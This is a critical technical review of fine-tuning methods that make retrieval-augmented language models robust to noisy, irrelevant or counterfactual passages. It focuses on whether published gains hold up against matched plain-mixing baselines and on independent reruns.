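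Every round beats the starting model, by 3.6 to 8.9 points in subspan EM. Yet round 2, the best on the three training datasets, is the worst of the three adversarial rounds here and falls behind RetRobust on every metric. Round 1 leads RetRobust by 3.1 points in subspan EM. Zhu and colleagues write that their method still surpasses the baselines, but this is true only of rounds 1 and 3. A developer who chose round 2 for its results on the training datasets would have shipped a model that trailed RetRobust on new questions. The best result came before the attacker's training could have had any effect.

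Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of fabricated passages from zero to nine while keeping the total at ten. They describe ATM as comparable with the best rival methods when there are few fabrications and better as the number grows, with steadier performance across the range. They claim no clear advantage at zero fabrications, where the input is the top ten search results.

Each added fabrication in this test also replaces a retrieved passage. With nine fabrications, only one search result remains, and it often lacks the answer. The curves therefore combine the harm from false passages with the harm from losing passages that contain the answer. A model can keep its performance steady with nine fabrications either by rejecting them and answering from memory or by finding the answer in the one real passage, and the curves can't distinguish the two.

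## What other method papers compare themselves with

The evaluation of ATM lacks a baseline that adds false passages without training the attacker. The papers on the five methods below, which also train with bad passages, have similar gaps, so it is unclear how much of their reported gains a plain baseline with the same noise would have achieved. These methods mix counterfactual passages into training, order the training inputs by difficulty, add extra tasks, or change how the model weighs its input. Unlike RAAT and ATM, none of them picks passages by the current model's loss.

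### An early comparison with noisy fine-tuning

In 2022, Li and colleagues at Google compared plain mixing with a method called knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT). They trained five models with 3 to 540 billion parameters, two from the T5 family and three from the larger PaLM family. KAFT uses a mix of relevant, irrelevant and counterfactual passages. The model is trained to give the false answer when the passage is counterfactual and the original model's own answer when the passage is irrelevant.

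Their baseline, noisy fine-tuning, drops the counterfactual passages and always uses the true answer as the target. It is plain distractor mixing with the same amount of irrelevant text as KAFT. They measured two abilities:

- **Controllability** is how often the model gives the false answer after reading a counterfactual passage. The test uses only questions that all five original models could answer from memory.
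- **Robustness** is how often the model avoids copying its answer from an on-topic passage that lacks the answer.

With the largest model, KAFT scored 24 times as high as noisy fine-tuning on controllability and 6 times as high on robustness. The two did about equally well with ordinary retrieved passages. Noisy fine-tuning was also much less robust than no fine-tuning, probably because it trains the model to give the true answer even when neither the passage nor the model's memory contains it, which teaches the model to guess.

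KAFT changes both the passages and the target answers, so Li and colleagues also trained it without counterfactual passages. That raised robustness slightly, so the gain in robustness came from the targets. Most of the gain in controllability came from the counterfactual passages, but the quality of the other training passages also affected it. The table shows the effect of removing TriviaQA passages that were labelled relevant but didn't support the answer, in versions trained without counterfactual passages.

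| Training data | Unsupportive share of "relevant" TriviaQA passages | Controllability, PaLM 62B | Controllability, T5 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 63% | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT, passages that contain the answer | 35% | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT, stricter filter | 5% | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT, no TriviaQA | 0% | 52% | 69% |

About a third of the passages kept because they contained the answer didn't support it. Fang and colleagues also chose the gold passages for RAAT by text matching, so those may have the same defect.

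Low controllability is a fault only if the developer trusts the documents. In tests like those for RAAT and ATM, where the true answer counts as correct, a model that follows a false passage only 15% of the time would look robust. The study by Li and colleagues therefore can't show which training best resists false passages, and its results come from single runs. Li and colleagues also proposed, but didn't test, a loss that pulls the model's answer with an irrelevant passage towards its answer without one. ATM later used a similar consistency term.

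### RbFT and the baseline in its ablation

*RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts from the top five search results for each question and replaces each one with a defective passage at a set probability, which ranges from 20% to 100% in training. The replacement is a search result ranked below 50, a random Wikipedia passage or a counterfactual passage. To make a counterfactual passage, Llama-3.2-3B generates a wrong answer and rewrites the passage to fit it.

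They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on two tasks. In the first, the model gives the true answer from the damaged list of passages, which is plain mixing with counterfactual passages included. In the second, defect detection, the model labels each passage as helpful, possibly relevant but unhelpful, irrelevant or incorrect.

The main comparison tests RbFT against the untuned model, with and without retrieval, and against four methods that Tu and colleagues present as ways to improve robustness at answering time, but not against any fine-tuned baseline. RbFT beats all of them by wide margins. When all five passages were counterfactual, its Llama version scored 33.8 EM and the best rival, AstuteRAG, scored 19.6, which they report as a 72.4% improvement.

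The ablation does include a plain mixing baseline and trains a separate model on each task for the same number of steps. The table gives EM for Llama and Qwen, in that order, averaged over 3,000 questions from three datasets. The replaced passages mix all three defective kinds.

| Training | No defects added | 40% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 / 41.8 | 36.8 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 11.0 |
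| None, with AstuteRAG | 37.6 / 35.9 | 33.2 / 30.8 | 21.1 / 16.4 |
| Answering task only (plain mixing) | 42.7 / 41.5 | 39.2 / 37.1 | 29.5 / 21.2 |
| Detection task, plus answering from intact lists | 49.7 / 45.5 | 43.7 / 39.5 | 25.7 / 19.5 |
| RbFT | 48.4 / 45.4 | 44.4 / 40.6 | 31.9 / 24.0 |

When every passage is replaced, RbFT leads AstuteRAG by 10.8 points on Llama and 7.6 on Qwen. Plain mixing leads AstuteRAG by 8.4 and 4.8 points, so RbFT's lead over plain mixing is 2.4 and 2.8 points. That lead grows to 5.7 and 3.9 points when no defects are added.

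On these intact lists, RbFT also beats the untuned model by 4.6 and 3.6 points, so it gains robustness without losing ordinary accuracy. Plain mixing scores slightly below the untuned model, possibly because it trained on too much noise. If the five replacement probabilities were equally common, only about 8% of the training lists kept all five search results. The model that learned detection and answered from intact lists did best on intact lists, which fits this explanation. The ablation has no model that trained on intact lists without the detection task, so the gain from ordinary fine-tuning is unknown.

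RbFT therefore outperforms plain mixing because of its detection task, which a developer could add to any plain mixing recipe. The task resembles the classifier in RAAT but produces a larger gain, perhaps because the model must judge every passage separately.

The counterfactual test may also be easier than its name suggests. RbFT on Llama scored higher with five counterfactual passages (33.8) than with five random ones (28.2). On-topic text can help a model recall an answer, and rewriting a passage changes little if it never contained the correct answer. In one printed example, the question is which city was home to the group that took over the silverware firm Roden Brothers in 1953, and the answer is Montreal. The supposedly counterfactual passages name the buyer, Henry Birks and Sons, and give Toronto as the place where Roden Brothers was founded, but they don't give the buyer's headquarters.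 They are closer to retrieved distractors than to passages with a false answer.

### Ordering, relevance scores and reinforcement learning

*CL-RAG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains Llama-3-8B by curriculum learning, with easy inputs first and hard ones last. The easy inputs contain the gold passage and a rewritten copy of it, and the next ones contain the ordinary top five results. The hard inputs replace one of those five with a result for another question or a counterfactual rewrite.

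This model averaged 58.1 EM over four datasets with ordinary retrieval. Training on the top five results alone gave 55.7, and RetRobust gave 55.9. Removing the curriculum order gave 55.6, so the extra kinds of list didn't help without the ordering. The last of the three stages, with irrelevant and counterfactual passages, raised the score by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance on a test of about 18,000 questions.

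The curriculum didn't make the model less sensitive to noise either. Replacing one test passage with an irrelevant or counterfactual one lowered its score by 1.9 points, compared with 2.0 to 2.2 for the model trained on the top five and 1.6 to 1.8 for the untuned model. The curriculum did make the model more accurate at answering from search results, as RAAT did on RAG-Bench.

In *OpenDecoder*, the researchers multiply the model's attention scores, which set how much weight each part of the input gets, by ratings of how relevant each passage is. They also retrained RbFT and a plain fine-tuned model on Qwen2.5-3B with the same training questions, which gives an independent check on RbFT. The table shows F1 averaged over five datasets. (F1 is safer than their EM, which for the untuned model exceeds F1. Strict exact match can't do that.)

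| Test passages | Plain fine-tuning | RbFT | OpenDecoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten results | 29.7 | 34.2 | 34.9 |
| Second half replaced with weaker passages | 30.0 | 32.1 | 34.2 |
| All random | 22.8 | 25.5 | 27.7 |

RbFT leads plain fine-tuning by 4.6, 2.1 and 2.8 points on the three tests, similar to its lead over plain mixing in the original paper. But none of these tests contains counterfactual passages, and the second is mild, since plain fine-tuning scored no lower on it than on the ordinary results.

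The ablation in *OpenDecoder* suggests that noise training contributed little. On the middle test, shuffling the order of the training passages raised average F1 from 30.1 to 33.7, and adding noisy passages raised it to 34.2. Another ablation lists the same shuffled scores as "robust training", so a reader could easily mistake the gain from shuffling for a gain from noise.

*ARMOR*, from a different group (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying a correct one to imitate. The model is trained to decide when to search, label retrieved passages and answer. A scheduler favours the task whose reward is changing most. The training noise comes from the retriever's own mistakes.

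None of the outside baselines is a model given ordinary fine-tuning on noisy passages. The two that use reinforcement learning also skip ARMOR's supervised warm-up. With Qwen-3-1.7B, the warm-up model alone averaged 52.2% correct as judged by GPT-5, above every outside baseline, and full ARMOR reached 63.9%. In the ablation, standard reinforcement learning reached only 52.1%. The ablation therefore supports ARMOR's scheduler and new reward normalisation, but the comparison with outside baselines can't separate their effect from that of the warm-up. On HotpotQA, which ARMOR wasn't trained on, it beat the best outside baseline by 2.3 points on 500 questions, a lead too small to rule out chance.

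### The comparisons side by side

The last column gives each method's lead over the strongest plain baseline in its paper, which is sometimes the method's own starting model. The papers use different metrics and tests, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Base model | Training noise | Plain mixing with the same noise? | Test noise | Clean retrieval reported? | Lead over strongest plain baseline |
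|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAFT, Li and colleagues | T5 3B and 11B, PaLM 8B to 540B | Irrelevant, retrieved, counterfactual | Partly: no counterfactual passages, other targets | Made as in training | Yes | 24 times on controllability, 6 times on robustness (PaLM 540B) |
| RAAT, Fang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Irrelevant, retrieved, counterfactual | Yes | Made as in training | Yes, gold passage only | 2.5 points EM |
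| ATM, Zhu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Passages from a trained attacker | No | Passages from other models | Yes, as a curve | 4.3 points subspan EM, over its starting model |
| RbFT, Tu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B | Low-ranked, random, counterfactual | In the ablation | Made as in training | Yes | 2.4 to 5.7 points EM |
| CL-RAG, Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Other questions' results, counterfactual | In the ablation, as the same data unordered | Made as in training | Yes | 2.2 points EM |
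| *OpenDecoder* | Qwen2.5-3B | Low-ranked, random | Apparently not | Made as in training, or all random | Yes | 4.1 to 5.2 points F1 |
| ARMOR, Wang and colleagues | Qwen-3 0.6B to 4B, Llama-3.2 1B and 3B | Retriever's own mistakes | No | Same retriever, or a set share of noise | Yes | 11.7 and 12.9 points correctness, over its warm-up model |

Only RAAT compares its method with plain mixing of the same noise in its main results. RbFT and CL-RAG make that comparison in an ablation. All three methods beat plain mixing by about 2 to 6 points. Larger leads mostly come from comparisons that also change the training data, the target answers or the amount of training. All seven papers report results on clean or ordinary retrieval, and none reports a clear loss there for its own method. In two of the papers, other forms of robustness training lowered accuracy. Plain mixing scored slightly below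 the untuned model in RbFT's ablation. When Wang and colleagues retrained RAAT for the CL-RAG paper, it averaged 41.0 EM with ordinary retrieval, against 45.9 for the untuned model.

Test noise is the weakest part of these comparisons, because most of the test sets contain bad passages made by the same procedure as the training ones. Zhu and colleagues partly addressed this for ATM by using a different model to write the test passages. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) does the same for misleading questions, using Qwen-3-32B to write the training versions and GPT-4o to write the test versions. However, both sets follow the same three templates, such as a question with a false premise.

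### What a developer's own comparison can establish

Comparisons like these can show that a complete method beat particular rivals with particular settings on particular test sets. A good ablation can also show which part of the method produced the gain. Neither can show that a well-tuned plain recipe would fall short, because researchers usually know far more about tuning their own method than about tuning its rivals.

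There is no neutral way to set up the competing methods. *OpenDecoder* runs RbFT with OpenDecoder's hyperparameters, which may not suit RbFT. For ARMOR, Wang and colleagues use the settings recommended in the original papers, which may not suit a new base model. A separate hyperparameter search for each method, the control described earlier, multiplies the compute required.

Comparing against more published methods doesn't solve the problem. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) includes three fine-tuned baselines, RetRobust, InstructRAG and PA-RAG, which makes its comparison stronger than one with untuned models only. But the three differ in data, targets and training objective, so beating them does little to show which part of a new method matters.

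### Why matched baselines are often missing

The compute required is one practical reason. An answering-time method needs no training, while every fine-tuned baseline needs a separate run for each base model. Training KAFT on PaLM 540B took 12,190 hours on Google's TPU v4 chips, and a matched baseline of the same size would have needed about as many. Repeating each run with several seeds adds to the total.

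A paper's purpose also affects which methods it compares itself with. Tu and colleagues present RbFT as an alternative to slow answering-time methods, and it takes about 0.2 seconds per question, compared with 3.4 for AstuteRAG. Their main table has the comparison a developer needs to choose between those two, but it doesn't show whether the detection task is worth adding to plain fine-tuning.

Some methods are also hard to match with a plain counterpart. ARMOR's warm-up teaches a fixed sequence of steps and labels, and Wang and colleagues report that applying it to competing methods with their own formats would create conflicting objectives and make training collapse. A plain counterpart would need its own worked examples with noisy passages, and it isn't obvious which parts of ARMOR's format they should keep.

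Finally, researchers often treat plain mixing as a component of their method, so its score appears in an ablation under a name like "utility extraction". They could move that row into the main table without running new experiments.

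## Rival methods rerun on common data and newer models

The developers of these methods mostly chose and tuned their own baselines. A researcher with no method to promote can instead train several rival methods on the same questions and test them on the same passages. Ding and colleagues compared eight training methods this way and concluded that the benefit of elaborate training drops sharply in stronger base models.

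### Six passages and two losses

The test questions come from Natural Questions (8,757 questions), TriviaQA (8,837), HotpotQA (7,405) and WebQuestions (278). For each question a retriever fetched twenty Wikipedia passages, and the model received the top five at test time. Six of the training recipes use the ordinary loss and differ only in the passage they place before each training question:

- the gold passage, leaving out questions whose twenty results contain none
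- the gold passage, or the top result if there is no gold passage
- the top result
- the RetRobust mixture of Yoran and colleagues
- a random passage from the question's own results
- an irrelevant passage from another question's results

The random recipe draws from the question's own results, so it is ordinary distractor mixing with both grounded and ungrounded inputs.

The other two recipes change the loss. One is RAAT. The other is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises a model for doing better under some retrieval conditions than others:

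$$R_{\text{IRM}}(\theta) = \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

$R_e$ is the average loss under condition *e* (such as gold passages or noisy results), *m* is the number of conditions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Krueger and colleagues introduced this variance penalty, called V-REx, in 2021. The four losses used earlier (0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9) have a sum of 1.9 and a variance of 0.072.

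IRM trains on every condition and gives more weight to those with higher loss, whereas RAAT picks the hardest input. Differentiating the formula gives condition *e* a weight of $1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}(R_e - \bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the mean loss. With β = 1, the hardest of the four conditions gets a weight of 1.21 and the easiest 0.86. If β is above about 7.3, the easiest condition gets a negative weight, and training raises its loss.

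*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) shows, for a different use of the penalty, that its symmetry is a flaw because the optimiser can reduce it either by improving the worse context or by degrading the better one. The paper proposes blocking the penalty's gradient in the reliable context, which then serves as a fixed anchor. In RAG the easy condition is usually the one with a good passage, so a large β could lower accuracy when retrieval succeeds. Ding and colleagues don't report their β.

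With β = 0 the formula becomes plain mixing over all *m* conditions, which would be the matched baseline for IRM, but the study doesn't include that run. Its plain recipes show the model one passage per question, so any lead for IRM reflects both the penalty and more varied inputs.

### Average scores on four models

The table gives EM in per cent, averaged over the four datasets. Ding and colleagues report no RAAT results for the two Qwen models.

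| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 34.78 | 29.98 | 32.96 |
| Gold passage, other questions left out | 35.62 | 41.36 | 36.23 | 38.36 |
| Gold passage or top result | 39.34 | 46.01 | 38.68 | 40.75 |
| Top result | 41.66 | 49.15 | 39.33 | 41.16 |
| RetRobust mixture | 40.74 | 47.82 | 40.04 | 41.30 |
| Random retrieved passage | 41.07 | 48.30 | 39.40 | 40.72 |
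| Irrelevant passage | 39.82 | 45.87 | 38.27 | 39.72 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 | – | – |
| IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 | 37.73 | 40.56 |

IRM beat random-passage training by 5.65 points on Llama-2-7B but trailed it by 1.44, 1.67 and 0.16 points on the other three models. RAAT, which beat plain mixing by 2.5 points in its developers' test, trailed random-passage training by 0.43 points on Llama-2 and 3.99 on Llama-3.

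The evidence that an adversarial loss helps weaker models but stops helping stronger ones comes from Llama-2-7B alone. Qwen1.5-7B is also weaker than its successor, but IRM did worse than plain training on it, and the gap was smaller on Qwen2.5.

IRM also improved oddly little between Llama-2 and Llama-3, gaining only 0.14 points while all six plain recipes gained 5.7 to 7.5. Its scores on the two models are within a point of each other on every dataset, and identical on WebQuestions. It hadn't reached a ceiling, because plain training on Llama-3 scored higher. Ding and colleagues suggest that once a model is robust, an extra constraint interferes with learning from clean and relevant inputs. A penalty that was too strong for Llama-3 would have the same effect, and only a search over β could distinguish these explanations.

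RAAT was poorly matched to this test, for reasons unrelated to model strength. Its training inputs normally all include a gold passage, but the top five results often include none. Because the test adds no false passages, RAAT's training on counterfactual passages also had little chance to help.

### What the averages hide

The average weights all four datasets equally, including WebQuestions, which has 278 questions. On Llama-2, IRM led random-passage training by 3.4 points on HotpotQA, 2.8 on Natural Questions, 4.9 on TriviaQA and 11.5 on WebQuestions. Without WebQuestions, the average lead is 3.7 points.

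IRM's 11.5-point lead is too large to be chance, even on 278 questions, but it may come from undertraining. WebQuestions has 2,474 training questions. Three passes over them with 16 examples per update make 464 updates, or 58 if each of the eight GPUs processed its own 16, and the learning rate was very low (10⁻⁶). IRM computes a loss under several conditions for each question, so it may have learned more from the same data.

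WebQuestions also distorts RAAT's average on Llama-2. RAAT scored 5.8 points below random-passage training on that dataset but 4.8 points above it on Natural Questions, where its 42.91 was the best result of any recipe. On average, RAAT was 0.4 points behind random-passage training with WebQuestions included and 1.35 points ahead without it. On Llama-3, however, RAAT was behind on all four datasets.

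Ding and colleagues also trained a plain baseline on three random retrieved passages per question instead of one, which raised Llama-2's average from 41.07 to 43.76. This cut IRM's lead from 5.65 to 2.96 points, or to 1.0 point without WebQuestions. The plain model slightly outperformed IRM on HotpotQA and TriviaQA. With Llama-3, the extra passages lowered the average from 48.30 to 47.01, mainly because of a 4.4-point drop on TriviaQA.

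The TriviaQA results have another problem. To test transfer, the researchers trained models only on HotpotQA and ran them on the other datasets. Llama-2 with random passages scored 60.4 on TriviaQA, against 52.7 in the main results, where the training questions apparently came from TriviaQA itself. Other recipes and models show the same pattern. A model should not normally do better on a dataset after training on a different one, so the main TriviaQA runs probably used settings far from the best. Every run used the same learning rate, which evidently didn't suit them all.

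The transfer test gives little support to IRM. With Llama-2, IRM beat random-passage training by 3.4 points on HotpotQA, the dataset used to train both. This advantage did not carry over to the three new datasets, where the differences were −0.3, +0.7 and −0.9 points.

### The gap from worst to best

Ding and colleagues summarise their results as the relative gap between the worst and best recipes, which they describe as the benefit of sophisticated training. For average EM, they report gaps of 15.95% on Llama-2 and 10.92% on Llama-3, although the Llama-2 averages in the same table give 18.8%. They exclude the recipe that drops questions, which scored lowest on both models.

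On Llama-3, the worst recipe in this calculation is RAAT, at 44.31, and the best is plain training on the top result, at 49.15. The 10.92% gap is therefore a simple recipe's advantage over an adversarial one. A shrinking gap between best and worst means the choice of recipe matters less, whichever one wins.

Another headline figure, a drop from 14.65% to 4.36% on TriviaQA, involves no adversary. It compares training on gold passages with the RetRobust mixture on Llama-2, and with the top result on Llama-3.

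### From 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

The researchers repeated four of the plain recipes on eight more models. The table gives EM on Natural Questions.

| Model | Gold or top result | Top result | RetRobust | Random | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.32 | 18.00 | 17.16 | 16.27 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.61 | 25.53 | 25.01 | 24.63 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.08 | 29.86 | 29.46 | 29.34 | 0.74 |
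| Mistral-7B | 41.52 | 44.35 | 43.19 | 43.87 | 2.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.29 | 35.90 | 35.67 | 36.09 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-70B | 39.23 | 40.39 | 41.49 | 40.39 | 2.26 |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.80 | 46.05 | 45.84 | 43.71 | 2.34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.86 | 39.87 | 39.99 | 39.95 | 1.13 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that models of up to 3 billion parameters learn more from gold passages and larger ones learn more from random passages. The table mostly supports this, but Llama-3-70B did 1.1 points better with gold passages, and differences of less than about 1 point on this test could be chance. The gap between recipes also doesn't shrink steadily with size, since it is wider at 70 billion parameters than at 3 billion.

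Model family mattered more than size in these runs, with Mistral-7B beating Qwen2.5-72B under every recipe. The runs include neither RAAT nor IRM, so they don't show whether an adversarial loss stops being useful as models grow. The study doesn't test ATM, though an appendix describes its objective.

### The proposed explanations

Ding and colleagues measured confidence, the average probability that a model gives to the tokens of its answer, to explain why strong models might not need elaborate training. On HotpotQA, without tuning, Llama-2 was more confident in its wrong answers (95.8%) than in its correct ones (93.8%), while Llama-3 was more confident in its correct answers (97.5%) than in its wrong ones (91.3%). They interpret this as better calibration in the newer model, which would leave less for training to fix.

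Llama-2's figure for correct answers comes from only 3.3% of the test questions, because the untuned model rarely produced an exact match. Llama-3 separates right from wrong answers better but is still badly calibrated, with over 91% confidence in its wrong answers and an accuracy of 23%.

Training also changed the confidence gap in a way that doesn't fit the explanation.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
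|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 6.2 |
| Gold passage or top result | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Random retrieved passage | 11.9 | 12.8 |
| IRM | 12.5 | 15.2 |

The table gives the confidence gap, which is confidence in correct answers minus confidence in wrong ones, in points. Random-passage training produced almost all of the improvement on Llama-2. IRM added 0.5 points on Llama-2 and 2.3 on Llama-3. If the confidence gap explained the value of an adversarial loss, IRM should have improved accuracy more on Llama-3 than on Llama-2, but the opposite happened.

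The second explanation concerns attention. For one question, the researchers plotted how strongly each layer attended to each retrieved passage. After training on the top result, on random passages or with IRM, layers 9 to 16 of the model focused on the passage with the answer. The untuned model didn't do this, and it answered wrongly. The result fits the idea that simple training is enough to direct attention, but it is one example and doesn't compare weak models with strong ones.

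### Other reruns of RAAT and ATM

Two other groups have trained rival methods on newer models as baselines for their own. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted a model whose answers don't change when the same passages are reordered. They compared their method with RetRobust, RAAT and ATM on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, giving every method the same top five passages from each of two retrievers. Wang and colleagues included RAAT and RetRobust among the baselines for CL-RAG, also on Llama-3-8B.

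RetRobust is the only plain mixing recipe that all these studies share with the original RAAT paper, so it allows a direct comparison. Fang and colleagues and two of the reruns score by exact match (EM), while *Stable-RAG* uses subspan EM.

| Source of the scores | Base model | RetRobust | RAAT | RAAT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, original test | Llama-2-7B | 70.88 | 82.23 | 11.35 |
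| Ding and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 40.74 | 40.64 | −0.10 |
| Ding and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 47.82 | 44.31 | −3.51 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 55.90 | 41.04 | −14.86 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 47.08 | 47.50 | 0.42 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 47.47 | 47.94 | 0.47 |

None of the reruns reproduces RAAT's large lead over RetRobust. They all use ordinary search results rather than inputs built like RAAT's training data, so a lead that depends on inputs of that kind would probably disappear.

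But results also differ by about 15 points between reruns on the same base model, far more than the effect the reruns are meant to measure. In the comparison for CL-RAG, RAAT scored 14.6 points below plain training on the top five results and nearly 10 points below training on gold passages alone. Such a large deficit suggests a mismatch between training and test, or a poor implementation, more than a flaw in choosing the hardest input. The result doesn't show how well a carefully tuned RAAT would do.

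In the *Stable-RAG* tests, ATM beat RetRobust by 1.74 points on Llama-3-8B and 1.77 on Qwen3-8B, averaged over three datasets and both retrievers. The datasets have about 18,000 test questions in total, so these leads are probably not due to chance, but RAAT's smaller leads of 0.42 and 0.47 could be. On F1, ATM leads by only 0.40 and 0.88 points, and RAAT is slightly behind RetRobust on both models.

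ATM's lead still doesn't isolate the effect of its adversary, because RetRobust also lacks ATM's false passages, consistency term and shuffled lists. The shuffling seems to have helped. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the test passages for Llama-3-8B, ATM's average lead over RetRobust grew from 2.1 to 2.8 points, while RAAT's fell from 1.1 to 0.8. They give detailed training settings for their own method but not for the rivals, so it is unclear how much they tuned each baseline.

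Their standard fine-tuned model was also a poor baseline, because it learned to reply "I don't know" whenever the retrieved passages lacked the answer, and the scoring counts that as wrong. On Qwen3-8B it averaged 41.2, almost 7 points below the untuned model.

Some comparisons don't retrain the rival methods. The RetRobust entry in *Where Does Robustness Live?* is the published Llama-2-13B model, while the PA-RAG entry is a Llama-3-8B model. RetRobust averaged 56.1 over seven datasets, 4 points below the standard RAG baseline without robustness training. Much of that gap may come from RetRobust's older base model rather than from any harm done by plain mixing.

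### Whether ordinary fine-tuning can teach filtering

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* that ordinary fine-tuning is structurally unsuited to making a model ignore noise while still using relevant text well.

Their argument concerns attention scores. For each pair of tokens *i* and *j*, an attention layer computes a score from their vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Fine-tuning changes the layer's matrix *W* by ΔW, which adds an adjustment to every score:

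$$s'_{ij} = x_i^{T} W x_j + x_i^{T}\,\Delta W\,x_j$$

To filter noise, the adjustment must be much lower for noise tokens than for relevant ones. To preserve the way the model already weighs relevant tokens against each other, the adjustment must be almost the same for all of them. Liu and colleagues show that keeping each relevant token's weight within a fraction ε of its ideal value requires

$$\xi_r \lesssim \ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

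where $\xi_r$ is the largest adjustment among relevant tokens minus the smallest. For ε = 0.05, the limit is about 0.05. By comparison, cutting a noise token's weight to a twentieth of what it was, relative to the relevant tokens, takes a difference of about 3. The same linear rule has to produce both the large difference and the near-perfect uniformity.

Their remedy passes the adjustment through a curve before adding it to the score:

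$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\max(\xi\tanh x,\;x) & x\ge 0\\ \min(\xi\tanh x,\;x) & x<0\end{cases}$$

Here ξ is a constant, such as 5. With that value, adjustments of 1 and −1 become 3.8 and −3.8, so a small difference becomes a large one. Adjustments of 3 and 4 become 4.98 and 5.00, so relevant tokens get nearly equal boosts. Above 5 the curve is linear again, so some relevant tokens can get larger boosts than others.

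The theorem is narrow because a fine-tuned model can answer well without preserving its old attention pattern. Liu and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that filtering and reasoning need different information and interfere with each other in a model of limited capacity. They concede that separate attention heads could in principle divide the work, but doubt that fine-tuning can reorganise a trained model that much without making it forget other skills. The formula also treats the token vectors as fixed, although fine-tuning the earlier layers changes them.

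In the main experiments, each input contains the gold passages and three retrieved distractors in random order. The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on the same inputs, a matched form of plain distractor mixing. Averaged over five datasets and both positions of the question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.2% untuned, 72.0% with ordinary LoRA training, and 74.2% with the new attention function.

The gains were similar on other models and with ordinary search results, as these averages over the five datasets show.

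| Base model | Top five results: untuned | Top five: LoRA | Top five: LoRA with *g* | Gold and distractors: full fine-tuning | Gold and distractors: full with *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 40.7 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.2 | 36.6 | 39.1 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 | 44.1 | 45.7 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on the top five results by 13 to 16 points, and the new function added about 2. These figures don't support the claim that standard fine-tuning is often ineffective, though part of the gain from fine-tuning must come from learning the style of the questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, LoRA training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 53.7% to 95.3%, so distractors can account for at most 4.7 points of remaining loss. The tests have no gold-only condition, so the remaining loss due to distractors on the other datasets is unknown.

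With LoRA training, putting the question before the passages instead of after them raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 62.6% to 65.7%. The new attention function with ξ = 5 then raised it to 67.6%, a smaller gain.

Liu and colleagues didn't run RetRobust, RAAT or any other robust training method. Their reason is that those methods change the training data or procedure, while theirs changes how attention works. The distinction is fair, and a developer could combine their attention function with either plain mixing or an adversary. Without those comparisons, though, the paper has no evidence on whether an adversary teaches filtering better than plain training does.

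### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

Newer and larger models tend to be more robust to noise before any robustness training, which leaves less for that training to improve. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was more sensitive to noisy passages than one with 8 billion. On the *RARE* benchmark (2025), robustness also generally rose with size, but not reliably. Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-14B, and Qwen3-8B beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

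*Stable-RAG* reports results for the same methods on an older and a newer model of the same size, which allows a more direct check. The table shows each method's lead over the untuned model with retrieval, in points of subspan EM.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RetRobust | 1.42 | −0.61 |
| RAAT | 1.84 | −0.14 |
| ATM | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| Stable-RAG | 6.68 | 2.19 |

Every method helped less on Qwen3-8B, the newer model, which agrees with the general conclusion of Ding and colleagues. But plain mixing lost as much of its benefit as the adversarial methods did, so their small leads over it stayed the same. Two models from different developers are weak evidence for a trend.

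Other methods appear to keep their gains. *ReFilter* (2026), which adds a trained filter for retrieved information to the model, still beat its baselines with base models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. These models were trained on questions from the target dataset, so part of the gain may come from that training. The method also changes the model's structure and does not use an adversary.

Noise can also hurt strong untuned models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting text to eleven benchmarks covering retrieval, reasoning, tool use and alignment. The average score of Gemini-2.5-Pro, a reasoning model from Google, fell from 77.8 to 70.8 when each problem came with one random document, and misleading text written for the question lowered it more.

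Lee and colleagues also trained smaller reasoning models on noisy examples, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning sometimes lowered their scores sharply. On the benchmarks with random documents, Qwen3-4B averaged 35.7 before training, 21.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 38.1 after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. On MuSiQue alone, the scores were 60.4, 28.7 and 58.6, in the same order. They attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites skills the model already had.

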